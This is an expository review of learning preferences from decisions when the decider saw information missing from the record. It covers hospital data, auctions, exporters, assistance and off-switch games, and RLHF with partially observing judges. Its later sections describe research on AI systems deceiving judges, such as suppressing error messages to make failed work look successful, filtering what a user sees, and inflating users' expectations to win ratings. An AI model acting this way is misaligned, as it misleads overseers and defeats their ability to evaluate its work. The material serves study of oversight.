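In the blood pressure case, suppose each patient needs a single decision with no later consequences. Benac and colleagues use a softmax rule with α at about 3.3, so the base reward puts Treatment B ahead by ln(0.75/0.25)/3.3, or about 0.33. If the adjusted rewards must give every recorded treatment a probability of 95%, the correct treatment has to be ahead by 0.88. This requires an adjustment of 0.55 for a patient with high blood pressure and 1.21 for one with low blood pressure. The average across patients is 0.72. With α at 1, the average would be 2.4, so it is useful only for comparing datasets under the same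 settings.

### Results in navigation, cancer and intensive care

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, a cancer simulator and real intensive care records. In the simplest navigation task, the demonstrator moves up to a central square and then turns left or right, depending on a hidden fact that stays the same throughout the episode. The learner sees only the demonstrator's position. Two longer tasks add a second turn, which depends either on the same hidden fact or on a separate one.

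The cancer simulator involves 30 monthly decisions about whether to give chemotherapy. The researchers hid different parts of the patient's state from the learner, including the amount of quiescent (non-growing) tumour tissue. The intensive care data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and cover 1,684 stays by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Every hour, the doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

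The table shows how often the learner predicted the recorded action. For navigation, the figures cover only the places where the hidden fact matters.

| Task and recorded information | Base reward | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
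| Cancer, all but quiescent tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation results are the strongest evidence for the method, because the researchers knew exactly what was missing. The adjustment was about the same size whether one hidden fact affected one turn or two, and more than twice as large with two hidden facts. The adjustments also separated the episodes into two groups with one hidden fact and four with two, which matches the real situations.

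In the cancer simulator, the size of the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more information. The largest adjustments fell in the months where the base reward predicted badly, so the method can also show where information may be missing. In the intensive care records, adding measurements that hardly predict treatment left the size almost unchanged, while adding all the recorded measurements cut it by more than half. The size therefore depends on more than the number of columns missing from a dataset.

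The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. In intensive care, the learner had 30 points and four possible actions, so it could set 120 values of z for each stay, while the average stay has about 60 hourly decisions. The penalty keeps most of the values small, but the learner fits them to the same actions it then has to predict. Benac and colleagues point out that an unrestricted adjustment could match every action by encoding the whole sequence. They compare their 90% with 50 to 60% for the best earlier methods on this task, but those methods did not adjust the reward to each stay.

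A more useful test would give the learner everything the demonstrator saw. None of the navigation or cancer runs did this, so the results do not show how far above zero the measure would be when no information is missing. Without that figure, it is hard to say how much of the 5.63 in intensive care comes from bedside observations that were never recorded in the database and how much from ordinary inconsistency.

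### Missing information, different goals or habit

The adjustment is a change in reward, so it can represent a difference in what doctors wanted as easily as a difference in what they saw. Suppose blood pressure does not affect the choice between Treatments A and B, but a quarter of the doctors prefer Treatment A because they trained at a hospital that favours it. The record is the same as before, and the adjustments again average 0.72. They would also average 0.72 if every doctor chose Treatment A at random for a quarter of patients.

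Benac and colleagues acknowledge that other IRL methods explain variation between episodes by assuming several experts or several reward functions. Their method instead assumes one shared reward and attributes the remaining variation to missing information. This is an assumption about doctors that the model's fit cannot confirm.

The difference affects how the hospital can use its data. Suppose 80% of patients on Treatment B recover, and 40% on Treatment A. If doctors choose by habit and do not select their patients, this is good evidence that Treatment B is better. If they choose by blood pressure and give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, the comparison may only show that those patients are more ill, and they might have done even worse on Treatment B. Benac and colleagues recommend treating later analyses with caution when the measure is large. That is right if the doctors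 had hidden information, but if they were following different habits, the variation makes a fair comparison possible.

A record of which doctor treated each patient would help show whether blood pressure or habit explains the choices. If blood pressure explains them, a doctor with 20 typical patients has only a 0.3% chance of giving Treatment B to all of them. If most doctors each used only one treatment, habit would be the better explanation, unless the hospital sends patients with low blood pressure to particular doctors.

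A small adjustment does not prove that the record is complete either, because the base reward can account for the effects of hidden facts, as the position-based reward did at the bus stop. If a hidden fact always accompanies the same recorded state, no adjustment is needed.

### Bids for an oil tract

Economists met a similar problem in auctions. A company may bid high for the right to drill a tract for oil because it can extract the oil cheaply, or because its survey found a lot of oil. In a private-values auction, each bidder knows what the tract is worth to itself, and learning what the others know would not change that. In a common-values auction, the tract is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only its own estimate of that value.

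In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, an analyst can use a company's bid to infer what winning is worth to it. Suppose a company bids $7 million, which gives it a 40% chance of winning, and each extra million would add 20 percentage points to that chance. Bidding slightly more costs the company 40 cents per extra dollar on average, because it pays the extra only when it wins. The higher chance of winning raises its expected profit by 20% of the profit from winning per extra million bid, so the two effects balance when the profit from winning is $2 million. If the company is bidding optimally, winning must be worth $9 million to it.

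This figure does not show why the tract is worth $9 million to the company. Laffont and Vuong (1996), in *Structural Analysis of Auction Data*, proved that this ambiguity is general. *Testing affiliation in private-values models of first-price auctions using grid distributions* summarises their result as showing that, for any model in a broad class that includes common values, some private-values model predicts exactly the same bids. The class covers cases where a high valuation by one bidder makes high valuations by the others more likely. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, as with the driver's braking.

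Changing the number of bidders distinguishes the two explanations. Suppose the companies know nothing about a tract except their own surveys, whose errors are spread evenly between −$3 million and +$3 million. A slightly higher bid changes the outcome only when the company would otherwise tie with its strongest rival. With three bidders, a company in such a tie has one of the two highest estimates, which is $1 million too high on average. With six bidders, it is $2 million too high. This is the winner's curse, the tendency for the winning company to be one that overestimated the oil.

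| | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Common values, survey estimate of $10 million | Worth $9 million | Worth $8 million |
| Private values, profit of $9 million | Worth $9 million | Worth $9 million |

The analyst can infer bidders' values from their bids separately for small and large auctions. If the inferred values fall as the number of bidders rises, the bidders must be allowing for what their rivals know. Athey and Haile derived testable restrictions of this kind for several types of auction in *Identification of Standard Auction Models* (2002), and Haile, Hong and Shum developed a test based on the winner's curse in a 2003 working paper.

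The test works only if the number of bidders varies for reasons unrelated to the tract. If more companies bid on tracts that look promising in geological data the analyst lacks, the six-bidder tracts might be worth $1 million more on average. The value inferred from the bids would then be $9 million in both columns, and a common-values auction would look like a private-values one. In *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry*, Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna (2020) allowed for both hidden differences between tracts and how companies choose where to bid. They found common values in US offshore oil auctions, and important differences between tracts that the data did not record.

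Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter had more direct evidence, because their data included the market value of the oil and other minerals that each tract eventually produced. They used it to measure the winner's curse and found that bidders took it into account. Their data serve the same purpose as the roof camera that showed whether anyone had been behind the van.

### What Chilean exporters knew

A company deciding whether to sell abroad has to forecast its sales there and compare the expected profit with the fixed cost of entering the market. A researcher sees only whether the company exported. If the company stayed out of a country where it would have sold well, it may have faced a high entry cost, or it may not have known about the opportunity.

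Dickstein and Morales (2018), in *What do Exporters Know?*, studied this with customs records and an industrial survey from Chile for 1995 to 2005. The data cover 266 chemical companies with 22 possible destinations and 372 food companies with 34. They could estimate what a company would have earned in each country, including those where it did not sell, from its sales at home and the sales of other exporters.

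They then estimated the fixed costs under three assumptions about what the companies knew. The table gives the average yearly cost of exporting chemicals, in thousands of dollars.

| What companies knew | Argentina | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sales they would make | 868 | 2,621 | 1,645 |
| Only three basic facts | 349 | 1,069 | 668 |
| At least those three facts | 80–103 | 309–414 | 181–240 |

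The three facts were the distance to the country, Chile's total exports to it in that sector the year before, and the company's domestic sales the year before. The same decisions imply that exporting to Argentina cost either $868,000 or about $90,000, depending on how much the researcher thinks the companies knew.

The high estimates arise because companies sometimes enter markets that turn out badly and stay out of others that would have been profitable. A researcher who assumes that companies knew their future sales has to attribute both kinds of mistake to large differences in their costs. Because most companies do not export to any given country, a wide spread of costs fits the data only if the average cost is also high. For example, suppose every company expects to earn $50,000 before fixed costs, and 10% of them export. If fixed costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of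 $100,000, the average must be about $178,000. With a standard deviation of $1 million, it must be about $1.33 million.

The bottom row needs a different method because the researcher does not know everything the companies knew. Dickstein and Morales assume rational expectations, so forecasting errors average zero among companies that knew the same facts. In a group of exporters, average realised sales should then equal average expected sales. Exporters must have expected to cover the cost of exporting, which puts an upper limit on that cost, and companies that stayed out must have expected not to, which puts a lower limit on it. Both limits include a correction because companies with unusually low costs are more likely to export.

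The odds of exporting give two more limits. Using realised sales instead of the unknown forecast adds noise, and because the odds rise faster and faster as expected profit increases, noise can only raise their average. Knowing the direction of this error is enough to form an inequality. For the chemical companies, combining the two kinds of limit gave much narrower ranges than using either alone.

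### Testing a particular piece of knowledge

The same inequalities can test whether companies knew a particular fact. Suppose exporting to a country earns $160,000 before fixed costs if demand there was strong last year and $40,000 if it was weak. Companies that do not know which it was expect $100,000 and export equally often to both kinds of country. Companies that knew would prefer the strong markets. A researcher who assumes they knew could explain the lack of preference only if fixed costs varied so much among companies that a $120,000 difference in earnings hardly mattered. But the companies respond too strongly to facts they did know, such as their own sales at home, for costs to vary that much. No set of costs satisfies all the inequalities, so the researcher rejects the assumption that the companies knew how strong demand was.

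Dickstein and Morales could not reject the assumption that companies knew the three basic facts, but they rejected the assumption of perfect knowledge of future sales in both industries. They then tested whether companies knew how favourable conditions in each country had been the previous year. None of their eight tests rejected this for companies with above-median domestic sales, but six of the eight did for smaller companies. The larger companies' advantage did not seem to come from experience, since the results were the same for large companies that had not exported to the country the year before.

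Failing to reject an assumption does not prove it. In the chemical industry, the tests for large companies gave p-values between 0.10 and 0.14, so a larger sample might have changed the conclusion. A rejection can also mean that some other part of the model is wrong. To address this, the researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the fact they tested. If the model passes with three facts and fails with a fourth, the problem is more likely to be the fourth fact than the rest of the model.

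The cost estimates also depend on two other assumptions. The first is that companies have rational expectations. If every company overestimated its profits abroad by $50,000, it would export as often as an accurate company whose costs were $50,000 lower, and the researcher would underestimate the costs by that amount. The second is that the hidden part of a company's costs is unrelated to its knowledge of foreign markets. This may not hold for an owner with relatives in Peru, who may both know more about Peruvian demand and pay less to find a distributor there.

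Dickstein and Morales calculated what would happen if chemical companies that knew only the three facts also learned about last year's market conditions. If the estimates are right, the number of company-country pairs with exports would fall by 3.5 to 5.7%, but total exports would rise by 6.4 to 9.5%, because companies would leave unprofitable markets and enter better ones. Average profit in each market would rise by 17.5 to 20.6%. An analyst who attributed all the missed opportunities to high costs would recommend export subsidies, even though a market report might have been enough.

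### Doctors and drug prices

Dickstein, Jeon and Morales (2024), in *Patient Costs and Physicians' Information*, brought the same method back to medicine. They studied 10,956 prescriptions in Oregon for three similar diabetes drugs, where the amount the patient paid depended on the insurance plan. Doctors chose the patient's cheapest option only 38% of the time, not much more than the 33% expected if they chose at random. They may not have cared about patients' costs or may not have known them.

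Here the record includes information that the demonstrators may have lacked, as with the opening hours of the cafe. The estimated effect of a 1% price increase on prescriptions of a drug depends heavily on what the researcher assumes:

| What doctors knew about prices | Change in prescriptions |
|---|---|
| The exact price for each patient | −0.58% |
| The average price for each drug and type of plan | −1.69% |
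| Last year's average price for each drug | −3.57% |

A doctor whose prescribing doesn't respond to a drug's exact price must care little about price if she knows it, but if she sees only averages, she may care a great deal and have little to respond to. The assumption about what doctors know also affects predictions of how they would react to a price change. If three insurers halved what patients paid for one drug, its predicted share of prescriptions would rise by between 3.8 and 26.1 percentage points, depending on that assumption.

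The tests rejected the assumption that all doctors knew exact prices. Dickstein and colleagues also found that endocrinologists, who specialise in hormonal diseases such as diabetes, seemed to have more detailed price information than primary care doctors but put less weight on price. With full price information, primary care doctors would be 6.8 to 32.5% more likely to prescribe the cheapest drug, compared with 1.4 to 3.8% for endocrinologists.

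Some of the apparent ignorance could come from gaps in the data. Insurance claims show what a patient paid for the prescribed drug, but not what the other two would have cost, so the researchers estimated the missing prices with a machine learning model. If an estimate is wrong, a doctor who knew the true price and chose the cheapest drug could look uninformed.

### What each kind of record can rule out

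These studies differ less in their mathematics than in what their records contain besides the decisions.

| Record | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments and recorded measurements | A single consistent rule based only on those measurements | Whether doctors had extra information, different goals or different habits |
| The same, with the doctor's identity | Habit alone, if individual doctors vary their treatment more than chance would explain | Whether they respond to hidden facts or to changing goals |
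| Bids with a fixed number of bidders | Values that do not fit optimal bidding | Whether bidders have private tastes or private estimates |
| Bids when outside events change the number of bidders | Purely private values, if inferred values fall as bidders are added | What exactly each bidder knew |
| Choices with estimates of what each option would have earned | Knowledge of a particular fact, if the rest of the model is right | Knowledge of facts that the researcher did not test |

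The exporter study could infer more than the hospital study partly because companies' payoffs can be measured in money. The researchers knew how profit depends on sales, except for one number they took from earlier work, so only the costs and the companies' information were unknown. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how much an intensive care doctor values a higher blood pressure over a lower risk of side effects.

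A hospital can still improve its record by recovering a measurement missing from the database, for example from paper charts. Suppose it finds the blood pressure readings that 20 patients had before treatment, and the five who received Treatment A are the only five with low readings. If treatment were unrelated to blood pressure, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 15,504. The hospital could then rule out habit as the whole explanation, though the doctors may have been responding to something that accompanies low blood pressure, such as dizziness.

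## Learners that can ask, watch and act alongside the person

A learner that works beside the doctor can ask for a missing blood pressure reading, whereas a hospital that wants one from years ago has to search its paper charts. The learner can also describe a patient and ask which treatment the doctor would choose, cover one reading on a chart and see whether the choice changes, or suggest a treatment and see whether the doctor objects.

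The learner can ask the driver at the parked van "Was anyone there?" to find out about the private observation, and "Would you brake if you couldn't see behind the van?" to find out how much the driver minds a collision. A gaze record partly answers the first question without the learner asking it, but the braking record doesn't answer the second. People may also act differently when they know that a machine is learning from them, and the learner has to allow for this.

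### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) writes the reward as R(s, a, a′; θ), where s is the state, a and a′ are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ describes what the person wants. The person sees θ at the start, while the robot has only a prior distribution over it. Both see the state and each other's actions. If the robot learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it is rewarded when she gets coffee, but it doesn't acquire her taste for coffee.

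The person has a reason to teach the robot because they share a reward. In one of the paper's examples, a person and then a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person can make two items, and the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that starts with every value of θ equally likely and treats this as ordinary behaviour concludes only that θ is above 0.5, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that she values them about equally, and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her choice lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour to teach.

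θ is the only thing the robot can't see, so it needs to keep track of just the current state and its belief about θ. Later work has mostly kept this simplification. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) has the learner act at the same time as a person who knows the reward, and proves that ideal environments for learning the reward exist, in line with the earlier results on varied environments. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also treat the person's goals or preferences as her only private information.

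*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops the simplification and lets the person and the assistant each receive observations that the other may not have. The assistant then has to consider θ and the person's private facts together, which in the worst case makes the best pair of policies exponentially harder to compute.

### An instruction to stop

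Suppose a robot is vacuuming the kitchen when the person at the stove says "Stop". She may dislike the noise while she cooks, or she may have seen broken glass that the robot's camera missed. The robot should stop either way, but the two explanations call for opposite behaviour afterwards.

| What happens next | She dislikes the noise | She saw broken glass |
|---|---|---|
| An hour later she goes out, and nobody has swept the floor | Clean | Stay out |
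| The next day she is cooking, and the floor is clear | Stay out | Clean |

Suppose 10% of people dislike the noise and say "stop" every time. The others say it only when they see glass, which is on the floor on 5% of days. The robot then hears "stop" on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% of days. When it does, the probability that she dislikes the noise is 0.1/0.145, or 69%, and the probability of glass is 0.05/0.145, or 34%. These add up to more than 100% because both can be true at once.

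Cleaning is normally worth 2 units, but −3 if the noise bothers her and −10 if there is glass. An hour later, when she has gone out, the expected reward for cleaning is 0.66 × 2 − 0.34 × 10, or about −2.1. The next day, with the floor clear, it is 0.31 × 2 − 0.69 × 3, or about −1.4. The robot should therefore stay out both times, although one of these decisions is wrong unless she both dislikes the noise and saw glass.

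If the robot asks her why and she gives a full and truthful answer, it can clean whenever cleaning is worthwhile. This gains 1.3 units on average that day and 0.6 the next, so the robot should ask unless the question bothers her by more than 1.9 units.

It could also start cleaning the next day and watch what she does. If she lets it carry on, she doesn't mind the noise. If she says "stop" again, the probability that she dislikes the noise rises to 98%, provided that glass on one day doesn't make glass more likely the next. But this test comes too late to show whether it was safe to clean after she went out.

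A standard IRL learner whose record contains only the room, the time and her instructions would take "stop" to mean that she dislikes vacuuming. If she had said it only because she saw glass, the learner would needlessly stay out of the room the next day. Worse, if it had also learned that nobody minds noise in an empty house, it would drive over the glass as soon as she left.

### Altering what the person sees

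On the test track described earlier, an experimenter learned about a driver's preferences by blocking the driver's view with a screen. Emmons and colleagues ask when an assistant that shares a person's goals exactly would still have a reason to limit what the person observes. They define an action as interfering with observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but leave the person better informed.

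In one example, a person chooses between two computers for a job. Both are built around ordinary processors (CPUs), and they differ only in brand, which hardly matters to her. She cares much more about whether a computer is built around CPUs or graphics chips (GPUs), but the assistant doesn't know which she prefers and will later have to choose for her. If the assistant makes one of the two computers look like a GPU machine, her choice reveals her preference.

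She could reveal her preference without this trick by using a code, such as picking the first computer to mean that she prefers GPUs. But people are unlikely to agree on such a code, so Emmons and colleagues consider a person who acts naively, meaning that she takes the action with the best immediate reward when her choice can't affect the state of the world. They prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies requires either interference or a person who does not act naively. If both sides can send each other unlimited messages, at least one optimal pair requires neither.

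The trick works because the assistant designed the display and knows what she saw. It would fail if she had other information about the computers. For example, if a colleague had told her that the GPU machines were down that morning, she would pick the CPU machine, and the assistant would wrongly infer that she prefers CPUs. She might also stop trusting the display if she found out about the trick.

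An assistant may also hide things to pass on what it knows. Suppose a user wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, and is looking at a list of ten versions. The assistant knows which ones work with her other software but cannot tell her, so its best plan is to remove the others from the list. Each removal interferes with what she sees. But if she knows the assistant's policy, she can learn more from the short list than from the full one, so the policy as a whole does not interfere. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with this property always exists. Even single acts of interference are unnecessary if the assistant has no private information or can send her unlimited messages.

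This kind of filtering makes her later choices harder to interpret. A learner that sees which versions she installed, but not which ones the assistant removed, could conclude that she disliked a version when it was actually incompatible.

Interference can also help someone who makes mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth nothing, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary shows which setting is right, while the full manual also shows how much it is worth. With softmax choice and α = 1, she earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she often chooses wrongly when she knows the right setting is worth only 1. A learner that didn't know which document she had read would misjudge the rewards when inferring them from her errors.

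In simulations by Emmons and colleagues, an assistant hid some of five products from a simulated person before she chose one. The more the assistant knew that she did not, the more products it was worth hiding, but hiding a product kept her from using what she knew about it. The researchers did not run the experiment with real people.

### The off switch when both sides have private information

In the original off-switch game, an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The person knows her own preferences and everything the AI knows, so the AI loses nothing by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information that the other lacks.

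In their example, an AI has some code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Reward for running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average reward is 1. The average reward rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then infer from the AI's waiting that the code is modern.

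Garber and colleagues prove that if either the person's or the AI's observations add nothing to what the other has seen, the better-informed one can decide alone. When each has seen something the other hasn't, there is no simple rule. Giving the person more information can make the AI wait less. In a variant with three system versions, the AI always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one kind of code without asking, and the average reward rises from 1 to 1.33. Giving the AI less information can also make it wait less. The AI can always wait if it can report everything it has seen, and it never needs to wait if the person can report everything she has seen.

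These results assume a rational person, a shared reward, free feedback, a single round and rules that both sides know. They also treat preferences and facts alike, because Garber and colleagues include what the person wants in the state of the world that she observes. We could replace "version 1.0" with "a person who hates modern code" without changing any result. This makes sense for a single decision, since the AI should not run code that would crash her computer or that she simply doesn't want. But the reason matters for later decisions, as with the robot in the kitchen, and this game doesn't include any.

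### Judges who see less than the system

People who judge an AI system's work often see less than the system does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns a reward function from their choices. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when people see only part of each example, such as a log of the commands the system ran.

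In their model, a judge who sees an observation o gives each possible course of events s a probability B(s | o). If G(s) is the total reward of s, the judge values the observation at

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

and chooses between two observations by the softmax rule. Standard RLHF treats V as if it were G, so the system learns to do work that looks good to the judge.

This can go wrong in two ways. In deceptive inflation, the judge overestimates the system's work by more than before, so the work looks better. For example, a system may suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves a clean log. In overjustification, the system accepts a real loss so that the judge underestimates its work less. It may print a long log to prove that an installation worked, although the judge would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that wrongly looks best must show at least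 one of these faults compared with the truly best policy, provided that the truly best policy looks worse to the judge and each state always produces the same observation. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) adds that a worse policy can look best only if the judge's errors favour it by enough to make up for its lower true reward.

Even if the learner knows exactly what the judge believes after each observation, it can't distinguish two reward functions that give every observation the same V, apart from a constant. For instance, a log that shows a successful installation may look the same whether or not the system suppressed error messages. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that it did. If a normal installation is worth 6 and one with suppressed messages is worth 5, the judge values the log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9. Values of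 5 and 14 give the same result, but a system that adopted them would try to suppress error messages every time. More comparisons would not help, since each depends only on the average.

In other cases, the judge's choices and beliefs are enough to determine the total rewards up to a constant, as Lang and colleagues show for their example with the long log. They also tested both examples with simulated judges in four settings. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the judge's beliefs found it in three settings. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting left the rewards ambiguous.

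They also prove that if no ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. The strength of this guarantee depends on how well the judge's beliefs separate the possible rewards, so in a nearly ambiguous case, a small error in the assumed beliefs can still cause a large error in the inferred rewards.

People rarely assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that a judge thinks about features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw, and adds up their values. Suppose a working program is worth 2 and a security flaw −5. A judge who overlooks the flaw in a working program rates it 2. A learner that assumes the judge noticed the flaw would conclude that flaws don't matter. A learner that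 knows the judge missed it avoids this mistake but still can't tell how bad a flaw is. To find out, it needs to show the judge a working program whose flaw the judge notices. If the judge rates that program −3, the learner can infer that a flaw is worth −5.

Lang and Forré prove that a learner that doesn't know the judge's beliefs exactly can use a broader model. The model must be able to represent every combination of true values and ratings that the judge's real beliefs allow, and it must leave no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from large AI models, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this.

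The learner can also choose what to show the judge, including simulated situations. *RLHS* (2025) applies a version of this to chatbots that give advice. Users usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, so a chatbot can earn good ratings by raising their expectations. *RLHS* instead shows the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. If the simulation is wrong, the rating will still be based on a false belief, but the learner will have a record of what the judge was shown.

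Sometimes the learner can't see the whole state either. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward function based only on the current observation can't distinguish histories that end in the same observation. The paper bases the reward on the learner's beliefs instead, but errors in the learner's model of the world affect how the learner interprets every comparison.

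### Asking people what they believe

Most of these methods require information about what the person believes, and the most direct way to get it is to ask. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued for asking people for probabilities, although economists had tended to distrust what people say and rely on what they do. He proposed combining the answers with people's choices, which reduces the need for assumptions such as rational expectations.

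In the earlier example, two drivers both brake without being able to see behind the van. The first believes there is a 10% chance of a pedestrian there, and her collision penalty is 20 times her braking penalty. For the second driver, the chance is 50% and the ratio is 4. If they report their beliefs, the learner can infer that the ratio is at least 10 for the first driver and at least 2 for the second. It could then ask each driver how low the chance of a pedestrian would have to be for them to drive on. Accurate answers would be 5% and 25%, which give the exact ratios of 20 and 4.

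Asking also helps with ordinary tasks. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if some share of an agent's tasks is always ambiguous, an agent that never asks before acting keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. If it asks k questions, each of which divides the remaining possibilities evenly into m groups, the chance of a wrong action is at most 1/mᵏ. Three such yes-or-no questions would reduce it to 12.5% or less. This bound depends on the answers being accurate.

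Honest answers can be inaccurate. A driver who thinks there is a 2% chance of a pedestrian may round it up to 5%. If he brakes, the learner will infer a ratio of at least 20 when it should be at least 50. People may also forget, like the drivers in the simulator study who couldn't report a motorcycle they had just looked at.

People may also make up a reason afterwards. A driver who brakes out of habit may, when asked, decide that he must have seen something move. The learner would then treat his explanation as evidence about what he saw, when he had inferred it from his own braking. Asking before he acts would reduce this problem, though the question might make him look more carefully. The learner could also ask on every pass and compare his answers with the roof camera's footage. If he reports movement just as often when nobody is there as when somebody is, his reports don't help the learner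 tell whether there was a pedestrian.

People can also answer strategically. In an assistance game, the person has no reason to mislead an assistant that shares her reward, and Emmons and colleagues' result about unlimited messages relies on this. But a driver does have a reason to mislead an insurer. A learner could pay people for accurate probabilities, but such a payment is a bet, so it runs into the problem of state-dependent utility.

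Even in the kitchen, the person may find it easier to say "There's glass" than "You're annoying me". Suppose everyone who sees glass says so, but one in five of those who only dislike the noise say it too. Then 28% of the reports of glass that the robot hears will be false. The robot can check for glass by looking at the floor from another angle. No similar observation would confirm what she says she believed at the time, although over many days the robot could compare her stated probabilities with how often there was glass.
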